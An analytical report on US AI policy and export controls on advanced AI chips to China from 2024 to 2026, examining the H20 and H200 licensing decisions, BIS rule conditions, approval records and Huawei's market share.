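The table leaves out Vance's speech, which set out priorities without turning them into a government document.

| | NSM-25 (October 2024) | Order 14179 (January 2025) | Action Plan (July 2025) | National Security Strategy (November 2025) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Lead the world in safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Sustain and enhance global AI dominance | Win the race for global dominance | American technology and standards that "drive the world forward" | A lasting AI advantage for the military and intelligence agencies |
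| Measure of success | Superior technology and effective global norms | None given | The largest AI ecosystem | Economic and technological preeminence | Fast adoption and superiority over adversaries |
| Role of allies | Partners in an international framework for AI | None given | Customers for American AI, under pressure to match US export controls | Users of American AI, with rewards for matching US export controls | Recipients of findings about foreign AI threats |
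| Safety and rights | Central: safety tests, civil liberties and privacy | No mention of safety; AI without ideological bias | Less regulation, but tests for national security risks | No mention of AI safety | Reliable and controllable systems; no unlawful surveillance |
| China | Unnamed competitors trying to catch up | No mention | A rival for influence over international AI rules | A near-peer, with trade in "non-sensitive factors" | Unnamed adversaries and competitors |
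| Chip exports | No mention of export controls | No mention | Denial to adversaries, sales to allies | No passage on chip sales to China | No export measures |

The largest change is in the approach to global norms, which Biden had counted as part of success. Trump's advisers complained in the action plan that too many international bodies, including the United Nations and the G7, had promoted burdensome regulations or vague codes of conduct, and they wanted American diplomats to argue for rules that favor innovation. Neither president set chip policy in his national security memorandum, so comparing the two memoranda doesn't show whether that policy changed.

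### Changes of wording and changes of duty

The words "leadership" and "dominance" do not reliably distinguish the two administrations, since Trump officials use both. The White House fact sheet on NSPM-11, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, uses "Driving American AI Dominance" in a heading and says in the next sentence that Trump was "securing American AI leadership". The memorandum itself does not use the word "dominance". By October 2026 the White House had a website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, for its renamed policy. The site repeats the claim about the largest ecosystem almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", and quotes Trump calling the United States the "Leader in SI".

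The texts also differ in what they require. Vance's speech bound no agency. The strategy set priorities but gave BIS no instructions about chips. The White House described the contents of the action plan as "policy recommendations", and each needed an agency rule or a presidential order to take effect. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, nevertheless records the plan as "enacted".

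The same day, Trump signed an order on one of the chip recommendations, exporting the full stack of American technology to allies. The White House now lists that order among three "reshaping the country". The proposals to verify the location of chips and to control the parts of chipmaking machines still needed work by the Commerce Department. The administration therefore acted on promoting exports before restricting them, although the plan contained both.

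Order 14179 and NSPM-11 did create duties. Besides requiring the review of earlier AI policies, the order gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda. NSPM-11 gave the security agencies the tasks described above and canceled those in NSM-25. The canceled tasks included the Commerce Department's voluntary tests of frontier models and the intelligence agencies' list of weak points in the AI supply chain. The Commerce Department could still test models, because the action plan had already recommended that one of its centers evaluate frontier models for national security risks. According to Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, the main change was that the security agencies would now do their own testing and write their requirements into contracts.

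None of these documents changed a TPP threshold, a license requirement or a review policy. Trump could also rescind NSM-25 without loosening any chip controls, because Biden had put the controls in BIS rules, which stayed in force until BIS changed them.

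## How did the rules on selling chips to China change?

The Trump administration tightened the rules on selling chips to China before it loosened them. In April 2025 it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, which Biden had let the company sell there without a license, and in July it reversed that decision. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200. In January 2026 BIS changed its regulations to match, which was the only one of these steps to produce a published rule.

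### The H20, April to July 2025

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia directly that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, a step the regulations allow without a public rule. The H20 fell just below the October 2023 thresholds, which the government left unchanged. The license requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips) or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia told investors about the notice on April 15 and expected to lose up to about $5.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments.

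The H20 is strong on these measures, and Biden's chip thresholds did not include memory speed. For three months, Trump's policy on chip sales to China was stricter than Biden's had ever been.

In July 2025, Becher recounts, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. The license requirement stayed in place, but officials promised to grant the licenses, and Nvidia later agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales. BIS published no criteria for its decisions, so outsiders could not tell which buyers it would approve or how many chips they could buy. The H20 was as useful in a supercomputer in July as it had been in April, so officials had either come to think the original concern was overstated or decided that other aims mattered more.

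### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia was reportedly preparing the B30A, a version of its newer Blackwell chip for the Chinese market. The Trump administration decided in November 2025 not to allow its sale, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Trump said that no other country would get the most advanced chips.

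On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200, the best chip of its previous generation, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a 25% cut. The change followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The announcement had no legal effect on its own. For five more weeks, BIS's published policy was still to presume that it would refuse an H200 application. BIS released its new rule on January 13, 2026, and it took effect two days later. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says the rule codified Trump's announcement. He is also one of the rule's sharpest critics, and the full title of his *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* calls the policy "strategically incoherent and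 unenforceable".

### Which chips qualify

Under the January rule, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if it is below the limits on both TPP and total memory bandwidth. The table compares four chips with these limits, using the manufacturers' published specifications. The MI325X comes from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor.

| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (limit 6,500) | Under both limits? |
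|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | about 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | about 8,000 | No, over both |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names the H200 and the MI325X as its two examples of chips that qualify. In practice they may be the only ones. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that the criteria for the linked 25% payment seem to fit only these two. The MI325X is under the limit on total processing performance by less than half a percent, which suggests that BIS set the limit so that the chip would qualify.

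The H20 is in the table for comparison, since it needs a license only because of the government's notice to Nvidia in April 2025.

The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's total processing performance (TPP) but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also puts the H200's processing performance at more than six times the H20's, and describes the H20 as a degraded H200. TPP matters most for training models and memory bandwidth for running them, so moving from the H20 to the H200 helps Chinese developers mainly with training, the use Biden officials had tried hardest to prevent.

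The H200 is also closer to Blackwell in training models than in running them. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* reports an Institute for Progress estimate that the Blackwell chips American companies use are about 1.5 times faster than the H200 at training models and about five times faster at running them. The B200's TPP score is 2.3 times the H200's, which suggests a wider gap in training than the estimate does.

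A Blackwell chip could still fall under both limits. The B200 consists of two large pieces of silicon, and a chip with only one of them would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a bandwidth of about 4,000. But in its summary of the rule, BIS confined the new policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States in January 2026. The amended regulation does not repeat that date, but it ties exports of each product to the amount sold to American customers. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, and so no export allowance. This closes off the approach Nvidia took under Biden, when it repeatedly designed chips to fit just below the limits.

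### The conditions for a license

An application for a chip below the limits gets case-by-case review only if the exporter also makes a series of certifications. Without them, BIS goes back to a presumption of denial. The main ones are:

- The exports will not delay any American customer's order for any of the exporter's advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times.
- Chips for China will not take up factory capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States.
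- Exports of the product to China and Macau will total no more than 50% of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use, and no military user or company on BIS's blacklist will buy them or get remote access to them.
- The Chinese recipient has procedures for screening its own customers and has described how it will physically protect the chips.
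- BIS has a list of the intended remote users who are located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela.
- An independent American laboratory will test every shipment in the United States before it leaves, though it may test a sample of the chips.

The 50% cap counts all American shipments since the product's launch, not just the current year's, so it is looser than it may sound. BIS defined it in terms of total TPP, but for a single model this is the same as counting chips. If American customers had received 1.8 million H200s since 2024, Nvidia could apply to send China 900,000 immediately, plus one more for every two further American sales. The H200 cap will probably grow slowly, since American buyers are moving to Blackwell. AMD's MI325X has its own cap, so sales of that chip to China would not count against the H200's.

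The condition on factory capacity could be much stricter. TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so when its lines are full, making an H200 for China may well displace a Blackwell for an American customer. Read literally, the condition would stop Nvidia from making new H200s for China whenever American demand exceeded supply, so it could sell only existing stock and chips made with spare capacity. But applying the condition requires judging what a factory would otherwise have produced, which Nvidia can do much better than BIS. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) also expected shipment timing to depend partly on how companies allocated capacity and booked advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory.

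The ban on military use is in tension with BIS's earlier reasoning. In October 2023, BIS justified controls on the whole country by arguing that military-civil fusion made it hard to identify purely civilian sales, but in January 2026 it asked exporters to certify that their sales were not for military use. BIS did not mention military-civil fusion in the new preamble or explain why exporters could now tell civilian sales from military ones.

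The conditions on remote use are just as ambitious. A Chinese cloud company that rents out H200s would have to disclose its Chinese customers to the American government, which could be a very long list for a large provider. If a recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that neither the recipient nor its customers will share the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of anything trained on the chips with users not disclosed on the license, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would prevent a company such as Alibaba, which runs a cloud business, from training a model on H200s and posting its weights online, since it could not know who would download them. Chinese companies release many of their best models this way.

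The testing requirement also lets the government collect a tariff on the chips. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must enter the United States for testing before they can go to China. A presidential proclamation issued alongside the rule imposed a 25% tariff on covered chips that enter the country on their way to customers elsewhere, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

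CNAS (2026) calls the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable", and IAPS also considers enforcement weak. The criticism is persuasive for the conditions on what happens in China. BIS promised to check exporters' certifications by whatever methods it deemed appropriate, but it set out no inspections of Chinese data centers, and exporters rely on the recipient for information about remote users. CNAS overstates the problem for the cap and the laboratory tests, because Nvidia knows how many H200s it has shipped to each country, BIS can demand the records, and the testing happens in the United States before export. Exporters also face legal risk if their certifications turn out to be false. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* accordingly warned companies about the cost of gathering the information needed to apply.

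### What BIS still presumes it will refuse

The rule left most of Biden's policy toward China in place. Chips at or above either limit, including the B200, still face a presumption of denial. So do H200s bound for the other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia.

Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States. If a distributor in Singapore applied to send H200s to Shanghai, or a Chinese company applied to transfer its H200s to another Chinese company, BIS would apply a presumption of denial even though the chips were under both limits. Without this restriction, exporters could avoid the American laboratory tests by shipping from abroad.

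The presumption of denial also still applies to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. Alibaba could get case-by-case review for H200s in a data center in Hangzhou, but not for the same chips in a data center in Malaysia. This looks backward if the aim is to keep computing power out of China, and BIS did not explain it. The restriction makes it harder for Chinese cloud companies to use American chips in the foreign markets that Trump's advisers wanted American companies to win. It has also been difficult to enforce. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reported in June that officials worried Chinese companies had acquired banned Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries.

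### Does the rule preserve American superiority?

BIS said the rule was needed to maintain US "technological superiority". Its conditions were meant to keep China from overtaking the United States in advanced computing, in either capability or "supply capacity". This is a much less ambitious goal than Sullivan's in 2022, when he wanted "as large of a lead as possible", because China could close most of the gap and BIS's goal would still be met.

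The critics' main calculation is how many chips the 50% cap could allow China to buy. CNAS estimated almost 900,000 chips equivalent to the H200, and the Institute for Security and Technology cites researchers who put the number at just under a million. The estimates differ mostly because they depend on how many H200s Nvidia has sold in the US, which the company does not publish. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* quotes a CNAS estimate of around 2 million US sales, half of which would be a million.

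Both think tanks found that their figure was more than twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026. By CNAS's figure, those factories would make fewer than 450,000 H200-equivalents, so purchases up to the cap would at least triple the number of new chips available to Chinese companies that year.

Measured by TPP, 900,000 H200s equal about 6 million H20s, or nearly 400,000 B200s, but by memory bandwidth they equal only about 1.1 million H20s. The cap would therefore let in a very large amount of computing power for training models, but much less for running them.

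The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another think tank, explains why the number of chips matters as well as their quality. The biggest models train on tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, and companies need many more to serve customers and do research. OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, rather than for training or running the models it released. With 900,000 H200s, Chinese companies could build nine clusters of 100,000 chips each, or a few very large ones with plenty left over for experiments. Carnegie thought the most important question was whether the United States would sell China a few hundred thousand such chips or several million. It cited an Institute for Progress estimate that China would probably buy more than 2 million in a year if there were no restrictions. If that is right, the cap would hold China to less than half of what it would otherwise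 buy.

A rough comparison shows why BIS and its critics can both claim to be right. CNAS's figure of 900,000 implies that American customers have about 1.8 million H200s, more than four times Chinese factories' 2026 output of fewer than 450,000 H200-equivalents. If China also bought 900,000 H200s, the ratio would fall to about four to three. These figures leave out America's Blackwells and every other chip the two countries already own, so they understate the American lead, probably by a lot. The United States would still have more computing power, which is all that BIS's standard requires, but it would have given up a large part of an advantage that it could have kept by refusing to sell.

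These figures are upper limits, because officials can approve fewer chips than the cap allows and Chinese companies need their own government's permission to import them. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress six months after the rule took effect that H200 exports had been "minimal". The calculations are therefore better evidence of how much risk the administration was willing to accept than of how much computing power China gained.

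The harder problem for BIS is that every H200 sold to China adds to Chinese computing power, at least in the short run. To argue that sales help preserve American superiority, it needs to show a benefit that outweighs this loss. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from a technology policy think tank, offers the market-share argument that sales take money away from Chinese chipmakers, pay for American research into the next generation of chips and keep China's leading AI companies reliant on American technology. BIS did not use this argument in the preamble. It called the change "necessary" to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI and listed conditions that would limit the damage, but it did not explain why selling the chips would do more for that leadership than withholding them.

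### Developments up to December 2026

BIS does not appear to have changed its policy on the H200 since January. Its largest rule since then, which took effect on November 19, 2026, deals mainly with Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers, and Morrison Foerster's summary of the changes lists none to case-by-case review. Case-by-case review gives officials wide discretion. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. By November 17, Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, though the policy that allowed it to apply for licenses was still in force.

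Blackwell chips remained off limits, but Trump has suggested that this is temporary. ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) reported that he told Fox News in Shenzhen he would allow the sales in two or three years, "because they'll have something else". Less than two weeks later, the Times of Oman's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (2026) reported that he had ruled out the sales and praised two upcoming Nvidia chips that would surpass Blackwell. The two statements are consistent if he meant that China cannot have Blackwell yet.

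Trump was describing the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had rejected in 2022, under which China may buy better chips as American ones improve. The H200 decision follows the same logic, since it came when American companies were already moving to Blackwell. But BIS wrote fixed limits into the January rule, so Blackwell chips such as the B200 will face a presumption of denial, however old they get, until BIS raises those limits.

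Congress may soon take part of that decision away from BIS. On December 3, 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The act had not become law by December 5. If it passes this winter and the ban lasts only 18 months, the ban will end in mid-2028, a few months before the earliest date Trump gave for allowing the sales.

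## Does selling chips to China protect American market share?

Trump officials and Nvidia argue that selling weaker chips to China keeps Chinese developers on American technology and takes customers from Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. In 2026 the administration approved sales of almost 880,000 chips, but Beijing allowed in only a small fraction of them, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell while Huawei grew. This counts against the strategy, which depends on Beijing's consent. It is much weaker evidence on whether earlier US controls caused Nvidia to lose the market, or on what Chinese companies would have bought if free to choose.

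### The case for selling

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC on July 15, 2025, just after the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, that the United States would not sell China its best chip, or even its second or third best. But he said it should sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, argued that if Nvidia stayed out of China, Huawei would have the whole market there and could use the scale it gained to compete elsewhere.

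Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, told investors in May 2025 that China would have AI with or without American chips, so what mattered was whose platform it ran on. He has often complained that export limits force Nvidia to give up a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

The argument about developers depends on software. Programmers get the most out of Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a set of tools and code libraries that Nvidia has built up since 2006 for its own hardware. A company that moves to Huawei has to rewrite and retune some of its code for Huawei's equivalent, CANN. This is slow and expensive, but afterward the company has code that works on both kinds of chip and can buy whichever is cheaper or easier to get. Nvidia could therefore lose customers for much longer than a ban of a year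 or two lasts.

Chinese developers also influence which chips other people buy. Many publish their models for anyone to download, and a model tuned for Huawei's chips gives users in other countries a reason to consider Huawei. Nvidia warned investors in its report for the quarter ended July 26, 2026, that demand for its products could fall if popular open models run mainly on competitors' platforms.

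The strongest argument for selling is that the United States can influence who supplies some of China's AI chips, but not whether China has them. On this view, Chinese spending on Nvidia chips funds American research into the next generation instead of funding Huawei, a competitor. American companies stay ahead because the chips on offer are a generation old. China would also have more to lose from a breakdown in relations if it relied on American chips.

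### What has to be true

The argument combines several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false:

- Chinese companies will buy American chips when Washington allows it.
- Most of these purchases replace Chinese chips instead of adding to them.
- Losing the sales slows Huawei down.
- Developers who use Nvidia's software now are more likely to stay with it later.
- Nvidia spends the extra income on research that it would not otherwise do.

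The chip also has to be good enough for Chinese companies to prefer it to Huawei's, but not so good that it lets them catch up with American developers. As Huawei improves, this range moves upward, and the United States has to sell better chips to stay within it. Lutnick's assurance about the fourth-best chip was a defense of the H20 and does not cover the much stronger H200, which Trump approved five months later.

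### The case against selling

Critics of the sales argue that Chinese developers lack computing power more than anything else, so each chip sold eases the shortage that holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but that the ban on advanced chips was. In July 2025, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and 19 other security experts signed a letter urging Lutnick to stop the H20 sales, which they thought would speed up China's most advanced AI work.

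Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, argues that Huawei is limited by production rather than demand. The United States and its allies keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturers use older ones and get fewer usable chips from each silicon wafer. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce. In December 2025, McGuire estimated that Huawei would produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

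If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales to China don't take customers from Huawei. A Chinese company that wants 100,000 chips but can get only 40,000 from Huawei will buy all 40,000 and get the other 60,000 from Nvidia. China then has more computing power, and Huawei's revenue is unchanged.

Supporters of chip sales reply that Huawei's output can grow with demand. A company with guaranteed customers can borrow, build factories and learn from its mistakes, so the orders it wins this year help determine what it can make in three years. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, said in August 2025 that US restrictions were fueling Chinese chipmaking, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*.

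Critics answer that Huawei already has plenty of money. It spent about 180 billion yuan ($25 billion) on research in 2024, when its main businesses were telecommunications equipment and consumer devices. In the same year, Beijing set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan. If the main limit is chipmaking machines that China cannot buy, taking some of Huawei's sales will make little difference. This argument seems right for the next year or two, but it is less convincing over a decade because Chinese toolmakers may learn to build the machines themselves, partly with money from customers such as Huawei.

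Critics also argue that Beijing has wanted its own chip industry for decades and will pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington sells. Supporters can accept this but reply that Chinese companies have different priorities from their government. Despite official encouragement to buy Chinese chips, internet companies bought Nvidia's for years because they were better and the software was familiar. On this view, American controls left these companies little choice but to buy from Huawei, which Beijing's encouragement had failed to do.

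China's dependence on American chips gives the United States leverage only over future deliveries, because chips keep working after they are sold. Cutting off those deliveries also gives every buyer a reason to find another supplier. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, then offered the same chip again three months later. A policy of keeping customers dependent works best if they trust the supplier, which is hard when officials can tighten controls overnight.

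### What Washington approved

Licensing decisions are normally confidential, so there was little public evidence about the size of the H200 program until November 19, 2026. That day Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish records of applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says exporters asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000.

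J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) cites a BIS summary dated May 11, 2026, showing that BIS approved 21 applications between December 2025 and May 2026. They covered 879,868 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips, out of 3,444,160 requested.

The table shows approvals for the buyers named in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). It combines each parent company's approvals with those of its subsidiaries.

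| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed | 75,000 |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed | 4,000 |

These buyers account for 572,000 chips, and the other 308,000 or so were for companies not in the table. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military (Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026). Their 272,000 chips are almost a third of the total. The committee also said some of Nvidia's applications named intermediaries that might be fronts for smuggling.

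The requests are the best evidence that Chinese companies want American chips. Nvidia applied on December 19, 2025, to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, eleven days after Trump announced the policy and almost four weeks before BIS published the rule. The 3.4 million total is probably higher than real demand, because exporters may ask for more than they expect to get, and two exporters may apply to supply the same buyer. But even half that total would be about 1.7 million chips requested in roughly six months.

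BIS approved about a quarter of what exporters requested, which is more than strict denial would have allowed but much less than a government interested only in market share would have approved. Nvidia described its approvals as "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes", and in its report to investors it called them "small amounts". They are small for Nvidia, which earns more than $100 billion a quarter, but not for China. The total is close to what CNAS estimated the January rule's cap would allow, which was twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to make in 2026, though its estimate of the cap covered only H200s.

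AMD's chips complicate the argument about software because they do not run CUDA. At least 300,000 of the approved chips were AMD's. Selling them would keep Chinese customers with an American company rather than Huawei, but it would also give Chinese developers a reason to learn to work without Nvidia's software. AMD may not have been able to deliver that many. Under the cap, it could send 300,000 MI325X chips to China only if it had shipped at least 600,000 to customers in the United States.

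### What reached China

The BIS tables mark all of these approvals "Approved, not shipped". EconoTimes notes that this label records the licensing decision and doesn't show whether any chips shipped later. Other evidence suggests that few did. In July, BIS head Kessler was still calling exports minimal, and Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more buyers were getting licenses but deliveries were still negligible.

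Nvidia reported that in the quarter ended July 26, shipments of Hopper data-center chips to China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-center revenue, or under $890 million. The company said it had delivered only "a fraction" of what its licenses allowed because the Chinese government was restricting sales. It had already written off $400 million on H200 inventory and purchase commitments as demand fell.

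In August, Chinese authorities began to let some chips in. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company was thought to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ended October 25, according to Reuters, at least 2.7 times as much as in the quarter before.

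If an H200 sells for $25,000 to $30,000, then $2.4 billion buys 80,000 to 96,000 of them. Reuters also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, which would account for a large part of that total. Ten thousand H200s can train a capable model, though the biggest American clusters have many times that number of chips.

On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from computing chips for Chinese data centers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

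Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval to enter the mainland, but this figure does not fit the others. At the same prices, those chips would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion, several times what Nvidia has reported in licensed sales. They would also outnumber all the Nvidia chips BIS had approved by May, which totaled at most about 580,000, excluding AMD's. Later licenses, or stock that Nvidia had not yet recorded as sold, might explain the difference. The location makes sense because BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, while Beijing can count chips there as outside the mainland.

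Something similar happened with the H20 a year earlier. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter ended April 27, 2025, before the administration's license requirement stopped the trade. After the administration agreed to license sales, Nvidia earned only about $50 million from them by late October, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library. In both cases, sales after US approval were far lower than supporters of the approval had hoped.

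### Why Beijing held the chips back

The Chinese government requires companies to get approval to import Nvidia chips, including those that comply with American rules, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). The government wants to reduce China's dependence on American technology, but Chinese companies need more computing power than they can get. It can approve imports case by case to give a few leading companies enough chips to stay competitive while leaving most of the market to Chinese suppliers.

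Lutnick wanted to sell China just enough chips to keep it dependent, but Beijing has been buying only what it needs to avoid falling behind. Sacks recognized the problem in December 2025, days after Trump announced the H200 decision, when he said China was rejecting the chips because it wanted semiconductor independence.

American officials may have made Beijing's decision easier. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remarks insulting, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese officials also asked whether Nvidia's chips were a security risk, after Americans discussed putting back doors and kill switches in them to combat smuggling. Nvidia denies that its chips contain either. But proposals meant to enforce the export controls, such as checking where a chip is, make the chips harder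 to sell to a government that already distrusts them.

Beijing also had commercial tools. Fortune mentions an antitrust investigation into Nvidia's 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox, and questions from Chinese officials about whether obeying US export controls discriminates against Chinese customers. An American supplier could therefore face penalties in China for following the conditions of its US export licenses.

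### Who supplies China now

The research firm IDC estimates that Nvidia shipped 678,000 data-center AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. This was 44% fewer than a year earlier and gave the company 34% of the market (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000.

| Company | Share of chips shipped in China, first half of 2026 |
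|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% |
| Huawei | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |
| All others | 19% |

The five Chinese companies in the table had a combined 47% share, and IDC tracks six more. This is consistent with the headline of another July report, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers shipped more than they had a year earlier.

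According to 凤凰网, IDC did not say which products make up Nvidia's 34%, or whether it had counted the B200 and B300, Blackwell chips that the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell in China. If licensed Hopper chips sold for $25,000 each, sales of under $890 million would amount to fewer than 36,000 chips, about one in twenty of the 678,000. The rest may include weaker products that need no license, older stock resold inside China, and smuggled chips. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. He and IDC could both be right if he meant advanced chips that Nvidia sells there legally. But if smuggled Blackwells make up much of the 34%, that part of Nvidia's market share comes from smuggling that the controls failed to stop, not from the decision to allow sales.

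IDC's percentages are also based on the number of chips shipped, not their computing power. A B200 and a much weaker inference chip each count as one, so a company's share of shipments could differ greatly from its share of the computing power that Chinese developers gained.

The figures give some support to the claim that Huawei can't make enough chips. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 from the first half of 2025, while Huawei's rose by at most 270,000. Huawei replaced at most about half of that drop, even though the Chinese government backed it and exporters had applied to sell 3.4 million American chips. Under those conditions, most additional Nvidia chips would probably have added to China's supply.

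On the other hand, Huawei's output seems to have grown faster than American estimates suggested. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, but by IDC's count it shipped more than 300,000 in the first six months. CNAS expected all Chinese factories to make fewer than 450,000 H200-equivalents in 2026. Huawei's main chips have a TPP of roughly 8,000 to 12,000, so 572,000 of them in half a year would equal about 290,000 to 430,000 H200s from Huawei alone.

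These comparisons are rough. Some of Huawei's shipments may have been older, weaker chips or used silicon it stockpiled before 2025. Estimates can also differ by a factor of two depending on whether they count finished chips or the pieces of silicon inside them, since some Huawei chips contain two. Even so, Huawei's shipments rose by as much as 90% in a year, so it is less tightly limited than the critics' argument implies. Neither side has a good public figure for how many chips Huawei could make if it had more orders.

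Analysts expect the trend to continue. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) wrote in June that Chinese chipmakers would probably gain much more of the AI server market. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast that foreign companies will be left with a tenth of the market.

Nvidia has kept its advantage longest in training. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips but ran into technical problems, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. This supports the claim that developers find it hard to leave CUDA. That difficulty also means they may stay with CUDA for some time without new sales, because Chinese companies already own many Nvidia chips and rent others abroad.

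### Does the money pay for research?

Nvidia's accounts contain little evidence for the claim that American research depends on Chinese sales. In the quarter ended July 26, 2026, when it sold almost no licensed chips to China, Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development, 64% more than a year earlier, and its total revenue more than doubled. In the following quarter, according to its results, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, about as much as it now spends on research in a year.

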